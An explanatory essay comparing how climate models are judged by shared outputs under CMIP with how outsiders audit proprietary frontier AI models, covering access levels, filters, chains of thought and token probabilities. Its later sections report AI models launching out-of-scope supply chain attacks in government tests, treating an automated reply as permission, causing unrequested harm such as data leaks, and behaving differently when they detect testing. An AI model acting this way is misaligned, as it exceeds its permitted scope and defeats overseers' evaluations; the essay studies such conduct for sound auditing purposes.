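# Comparing proprietary AI models by their outputs alone: the climate model precedent and its limits

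## What does it mean to compare models by their outputs alone?

Comparing models by their outputs means giving several models the same inputs and judging them by the results, without examining how each one works inside. Climate scientists have done this internationally since 1995 through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models and publish the results in a common format. A centre can take part without publishing its source code. The developers of the most capable AI models seem to be in a similar position. They want to keep control of systems that others could copy or misuse, while governments and outside researchers want to check whether the models are safe, and an exchange of outputs might satisfy both sides.

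In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes this claim and calls it unsubstantiated. Whether it is right depends on what an auditor is trying to verify and what the auditor could see instead.

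### The CMIP exchange

A climate model is a large computer program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. In a coupled model, these parts affect one another as the simulation runs. Many climate processes happen on scales too small for the program to represent exactly, so modellers simplify them. According to CMIP's overview of the project, every model has its own simplifications, so two models with identical inputs give somewhat different results. CMIP's founders wanted to understand why, and to learn which results the models shared. In the first two phases, modellers ran each of 18 models once under constant pre-industrial conditions and once with carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year for 80 years. More than 50 centres took part in the sixth phase, CMIP6, and the seventh, CMIP7, is now under way.

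An exchange has four steps. In the first, CMIP's scientific panel defines a common experiment. CMIP7 has eight baseline experiments, which *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes as the "entry card" for participation. One of them starts from a simulated pre-industrial climate, instantly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the air and continues, ideally for 300 years. Another simulates the period from 1850 to 2021. CMIP also provides shared input data on greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar radiation. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all centres use the same inputs, scientists can see where the models agree and differ.

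Each centre then runs the experiment on its own model. Outsiders do not operate the model or need a copy of it. During the run, the centre saves the variables on a list called the data request, which covers far more of the simulated climate than its average temperature.

In the third step, centres convert their results to a single standard, with one variable per file and standard descriptions of what the variable is and where and when it applies, so that a user can read the data from every model in the same way. CMIP's guidance for modellers also requires the files to pass quality checks before publication.

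Finally, the centre publishes the files through the Earth System Grid Federation, an archive spread over data centres worldwide, where anyone can download and analyse them for free. If an error is found later, the centre documents it, withdraws the faulty files and issues a corrected version. In June 2026 CMIP told modelling groups that the archive was ready for CMIP7 data. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes.

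In CMIP6, comparing outputs revealed a large difference between two models with very similar atmospheric components. Climate scientists use the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide to estimate a model's climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows when carbon dioxide doubles. Dunne and colleagues report that the American model CESM2 had one of the highest sensitivities in the collection, at 5.2 degrees, while a version of the Norwegian model NorESM2 had one of the lowest, at 2.5 degrees. Someone who knew only that the two shared most of their atmospheric design would probably have expected similar sensitivities.

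Centres do not have to hand over their source code. Neither CMIP's requirements for participants in the current phase nor the equivalent list for CMIP6 from PCMDI, a climate-modelling group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, includes it. Some centres release their code anyway, but García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026), in *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, obtained it for only 18 of 121 coupled models from past phases. Every centre must supply its results and a short standard description of its model: the components, how they relate, the grids on which they calculate, and references to published work. CMIP keeps this description general to spare the centres the work of writing a longer one.

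### The parts of a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each is built around a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so companies that sell access to a model guard the weights closely.

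The network works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of calculation. The values that it computes along the way are its activations. Weights stay the same from one request to the next, whereas activations are different for every input. The last layer yields a probability for each token that could come next:

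p(next token | text so far, weights)

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The user therefore sees one of many answers the model could have given, and may get a different one by asking the same question again. Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is text in which the model reasons before answering. The model generates this text token by token too, but the developer decides whether users can read it.

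The weights come from training. They start out as random numbers. Training software runs the model on a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and computes the gradient, which shows how that error would change if each weight moved slightly. Then it adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

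After a very large number of such steps, the model predicts text well. Developers then train it further by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, partly to teach it to decline certain requests. This process leaves training records: the data, the code and settings, logs, internal test results, and checkpoints (saved versions of the model from different points in training).

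People who use a chatbot rarely interact with the model alone. The company that runs the product usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. It may also add filters, which are separate programs that block some requests or answers. The output the user sees therefore depends on the model, the system prompt and any filters.

An outsider can learn much less from an AI model's source code than from a climate model's. Climate scientists write their equations into the program, where a patient specialist can find them. The program that runs a language model only sets out the order of the calculations. What the model has learned is in its weights, which nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program. The weights and training records together would be a closer counterpart to a climate centre's code. Google's comparison of input and output auditing with access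 to source code leaves out access to the weights and training records, which are the more serious alternatives.

### Levels of access

Evaluators sort these possibilities by how much of the system they can access. Casper and colleagues take three terms from software testing and add their own category for information about how a developer made and deployed the model.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to look for wording that gets around a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had, as far as was publicly known, relied mainly on this kind of access.

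Grey-box access adds some limited information from inside the model. A common example is the set of probabilities the model assigned to the possible next tokens. Suppose a model declines a request. The refusal reads the same whether the model gave the first word of a helpful answer a probability of 40% or one in a billion, but an evaluator who could see the probabilities would know how close the model came to complying. Grey-box access varies because developers can reveal more or less of this kind of information.

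White-box access lets an evaluator read a model's weights, activations and gradients, and retrain the model. Gradients help the evaluator search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers study activations to try to work out which internal processes produce an answer. Retraining can bring out abilities that the model has but does not show. Casper and colleagues distinguish full white-box access from a "de facto" form, in which the evaluator can run any of these procedures indirectly, for example through an interface that the developer controls, but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of evaluation techniques, the two forms permit exactly the same tests. It is reasonable to count both as white-box access, because they differ in whether the evaluator gets a copy of the model, which is a matter of security.

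The fourth category, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of how the developer deploys the model. An evaluator might have all of this and still be unable to query the model. This access can range from a "model card", the summary that a developer publishes about a model, to the complete documentation of training and testing, from which an auditor would learn far more. Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access both allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

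On this scale, CMIP gives scientists less than black-box access in one respect and more in another. A scientist who downloads CMIP data cannot try an input of his own, because the modelling centre has already run the experiment. But each centre must also describe its model, which provides a small amount of outside-the-box information, about as detailed as a model card. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement under which developers ran the same tests on their own models, published all the answers in a standard form and attached a short description of each model. In most outside testing of AI, evaluators have more freedom because they choose the questions.

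### Two identical refusals

A hypothetical case shows how comparing models by their outputs alone can go wrong. Two companies each offer a chatbot, and an evaluator with black-box access asks both for instructions to make a nerve agent. Both refuse. The evaluator rewords the request in 500 ways, and both chatbots refuse every time, in nearly the same words. Both would get the same perfect score in any table of results.

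The first company had removed the relevant chemistry from its training data, so its model never learned how to make the substance. The second company's model learned it thoroughly, but a filter recognises requests about chemical weapons and refuses them before the model processes them.

A thief who copies the second model's weights gets a model that can give the answer, without the filter. A user who finds a wording the filter doesn't catch can get the same knowledge, as can any customer for whom the company switches the filter off. None of these people would get much from the first model. Someone with its weights and the right texts could still train it on the missing chemistry, but they would need to have the texts already.

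More access would help the evaluator tell the two apart. Casper and colleagues note that an evaluator with black-box access cannot study filters separately from the rest of the system. The second company could switch the filter off for the test, and its model might answer. This would still be testing by outputs, but it would test the model instead of the product. If a model still failed to answer, the evaluator would have to ask whether it lacked the knowledge or had knowledge that its answers did not show, and might retrain it to see whether the knowledge then appeared. The companies' records could answer part of this question more directly, because the first company's would show what it removed from the training data and the second's would describe the filter.

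The 500 refusals establish that each product declined those requests on the day of the test, which is enough for some purposes. But they do not establish that both models are unable to help someone make a nerve agent, the claim that a government worried about chemical weapons would care about most. Developers make both kinds of safety claim, as well as others, such as that a model will behave in ordinary use as it did under test, or that its training left out certain data. Which of these claims can an outsider check from outputs, and which require access to the model's internals or training records?

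## Why has sharing outputs served climate science, and where has it fallen short?

Sharing outputs has served climate science well mainly because the shared files contain so much. Centres that take part in CMIP publish the temperatures, winds, humidity and clouds that their models compute throughout the simulated atmosphere. Researchers elsewhere have used these files to work out why some models warm more than others. But outputs have also been misleading. Around 2000, different climate models matched the warming of the twentieth century for different reasons, which nobody could have learned from the match alone.

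### What the published files contain

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and simulates time in short steps. At each step it computes the temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities in every box, then uses these values to compute the next step. These values make up the model's internal state, so a centre that publishes them, often as daily or monthly averages, shares much of what happened inside the model as well as the end result.

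CMIP7 asks for many atmospheric quantities at 19 heights, defined by air pressure. On a grid with one box per degree of latitude and longitude, one monthly map of temperature at all 19 heights holds about 1.2 million numbers. A 150-year simulation therefore yields more than two billion numbers for temperature alone, whereas a centre that published only the global average for each year would release 150.

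According to *CMIP7 Data Request* (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, 2026), the data request had about 30 variables in the first two phases of CMIP, 143 high-priority ones in the third, 986 in the fifth and 2,063 in the sixth. The CMIP7 list is about as long as CMIP6's, but 530 of its entries are new.

Each entry defines a variable precisely enough that two centres cannot easily publish different things under one name. It specifies the physical quantity, where and at what heights to record it, how often to record it, and how to average it, for example only over grid boxes that contain sea. The teams who wrote the list argued at length about albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects. Its definition in models is often loose, and users can calculate it from other published variables. They decided to request it only in exceptional cases, such as the albedo of sea ice, and with an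 explicit definition.

Scientists who want to use the data help to write the list, so a centre does not decide alone what outsiders will see. For CMIP7, five teams of specialists gathered proposals and held three rounds of consultation, in which the modelling centres also commented on what they could supply. The teams grouped the requests into 46 "opportunities". Each opportunity sets out a scientific purpose, the variables it needs, ranked by priority, and the experiments that should produce them. About 130 core variables have the highest priority, and CMIP wants them from every experiment. Centres may decline the rest, and some requests take more work than they are willing to do. In CMIP6, for instance, scientists often asked for a variable over only a few years of a long simulation, and many centres either saved it for the whole run or left it out. Even so, Mackallah and colleagues report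 that the vast majority of requested variables reach the archive.

CMIP is stricter about the description of the model. A centre must register its model before it can publish any results, and registration requires a short standard description called Essential Model Documentation. Software checks the completed form and then a person reviews it. Dunne and colleagues explain that users had complained of having to piece together descriptions from journal articles, websites and databases. On the form, centres give the "family" of the model and of each of its components, which helps users see which models are related. For a fuller account of how a model works, CMIP's guidance refers readers to the papers cited in the form.

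An AI developer that published only its model's answers would disclose far less than climate modeling groups do when they share their models' outputs. A closer equivalent would also include measurements of the activations that produced the answers.

### How different models reproduced the same warming

Even a large collection of outputs can mislead people who judge the models by one familiar number. The best-known case in climate science concerns twentieth-century warming and depends on radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that pushes the climate to warm or cool, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing because they trap heat. Aerosols, which are fine particles in the air, have a negative forcing on balance because many of them reflect sunlight.

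By the early 2000s, climate models reproduced past warming fairly well. Climate Audit's *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl as writing that all the models simulated a warming of 0.5 to 0.7 degrees to within 25%. Yet the same models differed widely in their climate sensitivity. Kiehl found this curious, because a model that responds more strongly to carbon dioxide should also have simulated more past warming.

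Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total forcing from human activity differed by a factor of two across a wide range of climate models, and that models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. Aerosols accounted for much of the spread. Their cooling effect was uncertain, and aerosol forcing varied threefold across the simulations.

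An invented example shows how the two differences can cancel. It ignores the heat the oceans absorb, which delays real warming, so warming equals the forcing multiplied by the model's response to each watt.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past forcing from greenhouse gases | 2.4 W/m² | 2.4 W/m² |
| Past forcing from aerosols | −0.8 W/m² | −1.6 W/m² |
| Total past forcing | 1.6 W/m² | 0.8 W/m² |
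| Warming for each W/m² | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Past warming | 0.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide (3.7 W/m²) | 1.85 °C | 3.7 °C |

The two models' simulated past temperatures match the thermometer record equally well. But when carbon dioxide doubles and aerosols no longer mask the difference between the models, model B warms twice as much as model A.

Other researchers found signs of the same compensation. Huybers (2010) recounts an analysis by Schwartz and colleagues of the models in CMIP's third phase, in which past forcing varied by a factor of four but the resulting temperatures by only a factor of two. This mismatch suggests compensation but does not prove it, because warming is not strictly proportional to forcing, partly because the climate takes a long time to adjust. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, a study of twentieth-century simulations,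 found that its models generally reproduced past temperatures well, "but for different reasons in each model". Future warming in these models depended much more on how strongly each one responded to forcing. The study therefore concluded that scientists could not narrow the range of projections by giving more weight to models that simulated the past century well.

The compensation may have come from tuning, as the title of the Climate Audit post suggests. In tuning, modellers adjust the uncertain parts of a model until it behaves acceptably. If some centres chose their aerosol values or adjusted their models' response with the temperature record in view, the match with that record was a weaker test than it looked. Kiehl's correlation fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a pattern across finished models cannot show what their makers did. Notes from each centre on how it developed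 its model would be better evidence.

It is less clear how far later models repeat the pattern. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* compared the forcing in CMIP5 and CMIP6 models with how their clouds responded to warming. In CMIP5, models in which clouds amplified warming more tended to have weaker forcing, so the two effects partly cancelled. In CMIP6 the relationship was weakly positive, which helps explain why the models' sensitivities spread further apart. The CMIP5 result resembles Kiehl's finding, but it concerns the forcing from added carbon dioxide, whereas the compensation Kiehl described came largely from aerosols over the past century. The change in CMIP6 therefore does not establish that the aerosol compensation changed too.

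### Tracing a difference to clouds

In the invented example, the outputs failed to distinguish the models only because the comparison used the wrong experiment. The CMIP experiment that abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide would separate model A from model B. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) used that experiment to study 27 real models from published files, without needing to read the models' code.

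When carbon dioxide quadruples, more energy enters the top of the atmosphere than leaves it. The surface then warms and sends more energy back to space, until the two flows balance again. Zelinka and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

R = F + λT

Here R is the energy imbalance, F is the forcing, T is the warming so far, and λ (lambda) is the feedback, or the change in the imbalance per degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative. For each model, the researchers plotted the imbalance in each of 150 simulated years against the warming in that year and fitted a straight line. The line's value at zero warming gives the forcing, its slope gives the feedback, and the point where the imbalance reaches zero gives the eventual warming. They halved this last figure to get the warming from one doubling of carbon dioxide, because quadrupling it is two doublings.

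For model B in the table, the line would start at 7.4 W/m² and fall by 1 W/m² for each degree. It would reach zero at 7.4 degrees, which gives a sensitivity of 3.7. Model A's line would start at the same height but fall twice as fast, giving 1.85. So researchers can use two published quantities, the energy imbalance and the surface temperature, to distinguish two models that had identical records on past warming.

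The method gave sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees for the CMIP6 models, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 for CMIP5. The average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 degrees. With so few models, this rise could be due to chance, but the wider spread was statistically significant. Flynn (2020) reported almost the same range, 1.8 to 5.5 degrees, for 25 CMIP6 models. Public archives allow this kind of cross-check because separate teams can analyse the same simulations without asking the centres to rerun them.

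Zelinka and colleagues then looked for the physical cause using radiative kernels, which are tables of how much the energy leaving the Earth changes when the temperature, humidity or surface reflectivity at a particular place changes slightly. They multiplied each kernel by the changes in a model's published fields, month by month, and added up the results to separate the contributions of temperature, water vapour and the surface to the model's total feedback. For clouds, they took the difference between the model's radiation with clouds and under clear skies, and corrected it for the other influences. To check that the results did not depend on their choice of kernels, they repeated the calculation with five other sets and got qualitatively the same results.

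Clouds were the main reason average sensitivity rose from CMIP5 to CMIP6. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if they shrink or thin as the planet warms, the surface absorbs more energy and warms further. This effect was stronger in CMIP6, mostly outside the tropics. To estimate how much feedback and forcing each contributed to the rise, the researchers shifted the feedbacks of one generation of models to match the average of the other, left everything else unchanged, and recalculated the sensitivities. The change in feedback accounted for 61% of the rise, and the same calculation for forcing gave 20%.

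This required spatial maps of several variables for every month of a long simulation, a control run for comparison, and separate figures for cloudy and clear skies. If CMIP had collected only average temperatures, the researchers could have shown that the models disagreed, but could not have traced the disagreement to clouds.

The published files did not lead Zelinka and colleagues to the responsible part of each program. The new cloud behaviour resembled what other scientists had seen when they changed how an American model, CESM1, treats water that stays liquid below freezing point. Those scientists needed a working copy of the model to make the change and run it again. The analysis of outputs narrowed the search, and experiments with altered models supplied a likely mechanism. The analysis also did not establish whether the more sensitive models were right. Zelinka and colleagues called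 for further work on that question because the answer matters so much for society.

### Experiments in place of code

When outsiders cannot read a program, they can sometimes ask its owners to run an experiment that isolates the part they want to understand. CMIP7 does this for the forcing from human activity, the quantity at issue in Kiehl's paper. Dunne and colleagues made three forcing experiments mandatory that were only "strongly encouraged" in CMIP6. In all three, the modellers hold sea surface temperature and sea ice extent at pre-industrial values, so that the planet can hardly warm. The baseline run also keeps the atmosphere pre-industrial. Another run quadruples the carbon dioxide. The third adds the effects of human activity on the atmosphere, and the difference in energy balance between it and the baseline is the model's own forcing from human activity.

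Someone who repeated Kiehl's study with CMIP7 data would therefore have a direct measurement of this forcing for every participating model. In the invented example, the experiment would give 1.6 W/m² for model A and 0.8 W/m² for model B, making it clear that the two models had reached the same 0.8 degrees of past warming in different ways. Shared input data alone would not provide this measurement. Dunne and colleagues point out that even when scientists specify the gases and particles, the resulting forcing can differ between models, because each one computes the effect on radiation in its own way.

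One optional experiment isolates the present-day forcing from aerosols. Others rerun the historical period with only greenhouse gases changing, only aerosols, or only natural influences such as volcanoes. With greenhouse gases alone, models A and B would warm by 1.2 and 2.4 degrees, so the compensation would disappear. CMIP also now recommends running the quadrupled carbon dioxide experiment for 300 years, which helps because the response in many models changes as the planet warms, and a line fitted to the first 150 years usually underestimates the final warming.

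New variables can serve the same purpose. Clear-sky radiation, for example, requires a modelling centre to run an extra calculation that leaves out the model's clouds. Once the figures are public, anyone can separate the effect of clouds from everything else without seeing how the model represents them.

Comparing shared outputs works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. Kiehl's paper appeared in 2007, but the experiments that measure a model's forcing became mandatory only in the design that CMIP published in 2025. In the meantime, scientists who suspected a problem had to rely on optional experiments where centres had run them, or try to estimate the forcing from other data. With the code and enough computing power, they could have designed and run a new experiment without waiting for a committee.

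### What the missing code hides

Two surveys have tried to establish how much climate model code outsiders can get. Añel, García-Rodríguez and Rodeiro (2021), in *Current status on the need for improved accessibility to climate models code*, tried to obtain the code for the 26 models in CMIP5. Where they found no download link, García-Rodríguez wrote to the modelling centre from his student address without saying that he was working with climate scientists, because the team wanted to know whether a member of the public could get the code. They sent a reminder after two weeks and, three weeks later, another message explaining who they were. After several months they had obtained 10 models, only three of them without difficulty. One of the ten came from a NASA group that had not answered their emails but approached them after a conference talk.

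The later survey covers all phases from the first to the sixth. García-Rodríguez and colleagues obtained code for 18 of 121 coupled models: one from the third phase, ten from the fifth and seven from the sixth. (One sentence in their paper gives 59 of 121, but these itemised counts add up to 18.) When they counted individual models, many of them close variants, they had code for 59 of 262. They recovered nothing from the first two phases because nobody had preserved the code, so some of the missing code is lost rather than secret.

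Both surveys included a questionnaire asking the centres that refused for their reasons, and neither received a reply. Possible reasons given in the surveys include national laws, licences on code inherited from other institutions and the cost of maintaining an archive. The 2021 paper adds that some scientists may be embarrassed by the quality of their programming. These guesses are mostly about institutions and licences, whereas a company that guards an AI model's weights also worries about misuse and competition.

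García-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that other scientists need a model's code to reproduce its results exactly, and that open code lets more people find errors and helps new developers understand decisions made decades ago. They also scored the code they obtained out of ten, using their own tool to assess features such as comments and nested loops. No model scored above 4.7. The French IPSL model improved from about 4.0 to 4.6 between two generations, after its developers had received such an assessment. These scores measure how readable and maintainable a program is, and a badly commented program can still compute the climate correctly.

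Their strongest claim, that without source code it "becomes impossible to diagnose discrepancies between models", goes too far, since Zelinka and colleagues traced a large discrepancy to low clouds without the code. But some discrepancies can't be diagnosed without it. If a centre's documentation describes one equation and a programming error makes the model compute another, the published fields will reflect the error. An outsider might notice odd results but would struggle to tell a mistake from an unusual, deliberate choice.

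Shared code also makes agreement between models harder to interpret. Añel and colleagues note that some models share sections of code and that outsiders know little about how these developed. If ten models agree but six of them use the same cloud program, the agreement is weaker evidence than if all ten were independent. Zelinka and colleagues allowed for this in part by averaging the models from each centre before testing for statistical significance, which reduced their 27 CMIP6 models to 19 cases. They acknowledged that models from different centres may also be related. The "family" entries in CMIP7's documentation should make such relations easier to find, although they do not show how much code two models share. Shared code also does not always lead to similar results, as the very different sensitivities of CESM2 and NorESM2 showed.

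The 2021 paper takes two positions that are hard to reconcile on whether the lack of code undermines the findings of climate science. It argues that nobody should accept a model's results as scientifically valid if the code cannot be made available, because others cannot verify them. It also states that there is no reason to doubt the results on climate change obtained with the CMIP5 models. The 2026 paper is more moderate. It reports no known evidence that results from CMIP models are invalid, and raises the concern that people could use the missing code to cast doubt on sound findings. This seems the better position. Few outsiders have been able to inspect most of the programs, so the absence of known errors is not strong evidence by itself, but scientists have other ways to test the models' output.

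Opening the source code may become less informative as climate models incorporate machine learning. García-Rodríguez and colleagues expect future models to combine conventional physics with machine-learning components. The behaviour of such a component depends on its training data and calibration as well as its code. They suggest that reviewers would need to examine where the data came from and how the training worked to assess it.

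### Observations as a referee

Comparing models shows where they differ, but they can all be wrong in the same way. Climate scientists can detect shared errors because they also have measurements of the real climate. Dunne and colleagues give the example of the tropical Pacific, where measurements show that the west has warmed more than average while the east has cooled slightly. On average, the models produce the opposite pattern. In both the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, the observed trends lie at or beyond the edge of the range that CMIP6 models simulate. If scientists had compared only the models, they might have mistaken a shared error for a reliable finding.

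Models can match the twentieth-century global temperature record for different reasons. To address this, Kiehl called for comparing models with a "diverse set of observations" covering average conditions, variation over space and time, and the response to outside influences, in a passage from *Frontiers of Climate Modeling* reproduced by the blog Science of Doom (2011). A model can match the global temperature through two errors that cancel, but the same errors are less likely to cancel in every region, season and variable. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* found that three models warmed the tropics too much over the twentieth century and the Arctic too little in comparison. It traced both faults to an unrealistic distribution of forcing across the globe, which a global average would have concealed.

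CMIP7 also allows more checks. Scientists have seven more years of measurements than they had for CMIP6. More centres will also give their models carbon dioxide emissions and have them calculate how much stays in the air, which scientists can compare with the measured amount. In CMIP6, models that did this were between 15 parts per million too low and 20 too high by 2014. CMIP is building software that will calculate standard performance measures from new results as centres publish them.

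Scientists cannot yet check projections for 2100 against observations. Measurements also still leave a wide range for the forcing from aerosols, so scientists do not know exactly how much warming these particles have offset. They therefore have to judge projections partly by how well a model reproduces the past and partly by whether its physical processes look realistic, and the published fields help with both.

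This reasoning relies on the model not reacting to being tested, which climate scientists rarely need to mention. A climate model applies the same equations whether its makers are testing it against the past century or projecting the next one, although they can tune it to look good on the historical record. A language model, however, receives the test as part of its input, and some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

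## What is the output of a frontier AI model, and who may see it?

CMIP's data request lists in advance what counts as a climate model's output. AI developers have no such list. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the company's computers produce several things that could count as the output, and the user sees only the final answer. An evaluator might also want the answer the model would have given without filters, the chain of thought that led to the answer, or the probabilities used to pick each word. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can get all of these, but the developer of a proprietary model decides who may see them.

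### Four kinds of output

The final answer comes from the whole product, including any tools such as a web browser, so it may change while the weights stay the same. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's new flagship model in September, reports how often OpenAI's models caused harm that nobody had asked for, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase, during tasks in realistic office software. Adding instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The instructions, which are part of neither model, therefore narrowed the gap between the two from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0.

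Without the filters, an evaluator can see how the model responds to requests that the product would block. The model may still refuse, because developers also train refusals into the weights. Some evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not had that training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to the unfiltered model and to the helpful-only version as black-box access, along with access to the full chain of thought and the answers of earlier checkpoints. This is consistent, since the evaluator only sends and reads text in each case, but two teams that both report black-box access may have tested very different things.

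The chain of thought can help explain an answer. If a model does badly in a test, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI points out in the system card that the chain of thought can help settle this if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not guaranteed. Most users of the leading proprietary models see at most a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI hid the full text when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic and Google switched to summaries in 2025.

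Outside evaluators sometimes get the full text of a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo did not have this access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often each model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested.

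Token probabilities save an evaluator from asking the same question over and over. To find out how often a model gives a certain one-word answer, he could ask a thousand times and count, or he could read the probability once. For a longer answer, he multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × ...

Charnock and colleagues expect this to give more accurate estimates than repeated sampling. It helps less with a model that reasons before answering, because the probabilities in the final answer depend on the chain of thought that preceded it, and the evaluator would still have to sample many chains. In 2025 OpenAI's API returned these probabilities for models that answered without reasoning first, while Anthropic's returned none. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access,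 so many evaluators do not get the probabilities either.

### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often gets access that customers do not. In August 2026 OpenAI explained that AISI had switched off the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol for a hacking test to measure its underlying capability. The same test included Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, neither model was on sale in the configuration that AISI used.

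AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same way before its release, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise it was given. AISI placed the model in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI published the results on September 28. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an out-of-scope supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

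OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a lower figure for Astra from AISI's testing, 60 of 499 runs (12%). In those tests, the count dropped to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, so no single percentage describes how the model behaves.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its chain of thought that the reply was probably automated. Someone who read only the messages might have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

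A customer would be unlikely to discover any of this, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. The rate with the safeguards on is more relevant to a company deciding whether to let its staff use the product, but a government worried about stolen weights needs the rate without them. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment was simulated.

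In December 2026 AISI reported the results of a later test that measured only ability, in which two OpenAI models took control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that helped the models, including the absence of human defenders.

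OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that customers who want broader access must pass an additional security review. If an outsider ran the same test on the public version and it failed, he could not tell whether the change in version or the stricter safeguards were responsible.

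### Who runs the test

Climate centres run the CMIP experiments on their own models, and frontier AI companies likewise produce much of the evidence about theirs, but the AI companies publish far less of it. For the Astra system card, OpenAI wrote, ran and graded many of the tests itself, basing some on difficult conversations from real use of its products. The card mostly gives success rates without the answers behind them. OpenAI also warns against comparing the scores with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test questions change over time. Readers of the card can't reanalyse the results or compare them with another developer's, which climate scientists can do with CMIP files.

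Mistakes are also harder to catch when a test is private. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. An outsider could have rerun HealthBench on the released model and noticed a discrepancy, but outsiders can't rerun the tests that OpenAI builds from its users' conversations and doesn't release.

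Outside evaluators can choose their own questions and do their own grading, which makes their results more independent. They still rely on the developer for access and time, and must trust it to provide the right model. Charnock and colleagues caution that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the version evaluators tested no longer represents the released one.

### Which model gave the answer?

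An outsider who sends a question over the internet cannot see which model answers it. This is easiest to study with open models, because many companies offer to run the same published weights for customers, and researchers can run those weights themselves for comparison. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) made this comparison for 31 services from nine companies, each service advertised as running one of four models in Meta's Llama series.

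They could not simply look for different answers, because even the genuine model seldom repeats itself. They compared two collections of answers instead. For 20 to 25 prompts, they drew an average of ten answers each from the genuine weights and ten from the service. They scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same character. Then they calculated a distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy. In simplified form:

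distance = (average similarity among genuine answers) + (average similarity among the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a genuine answer and one from the service)

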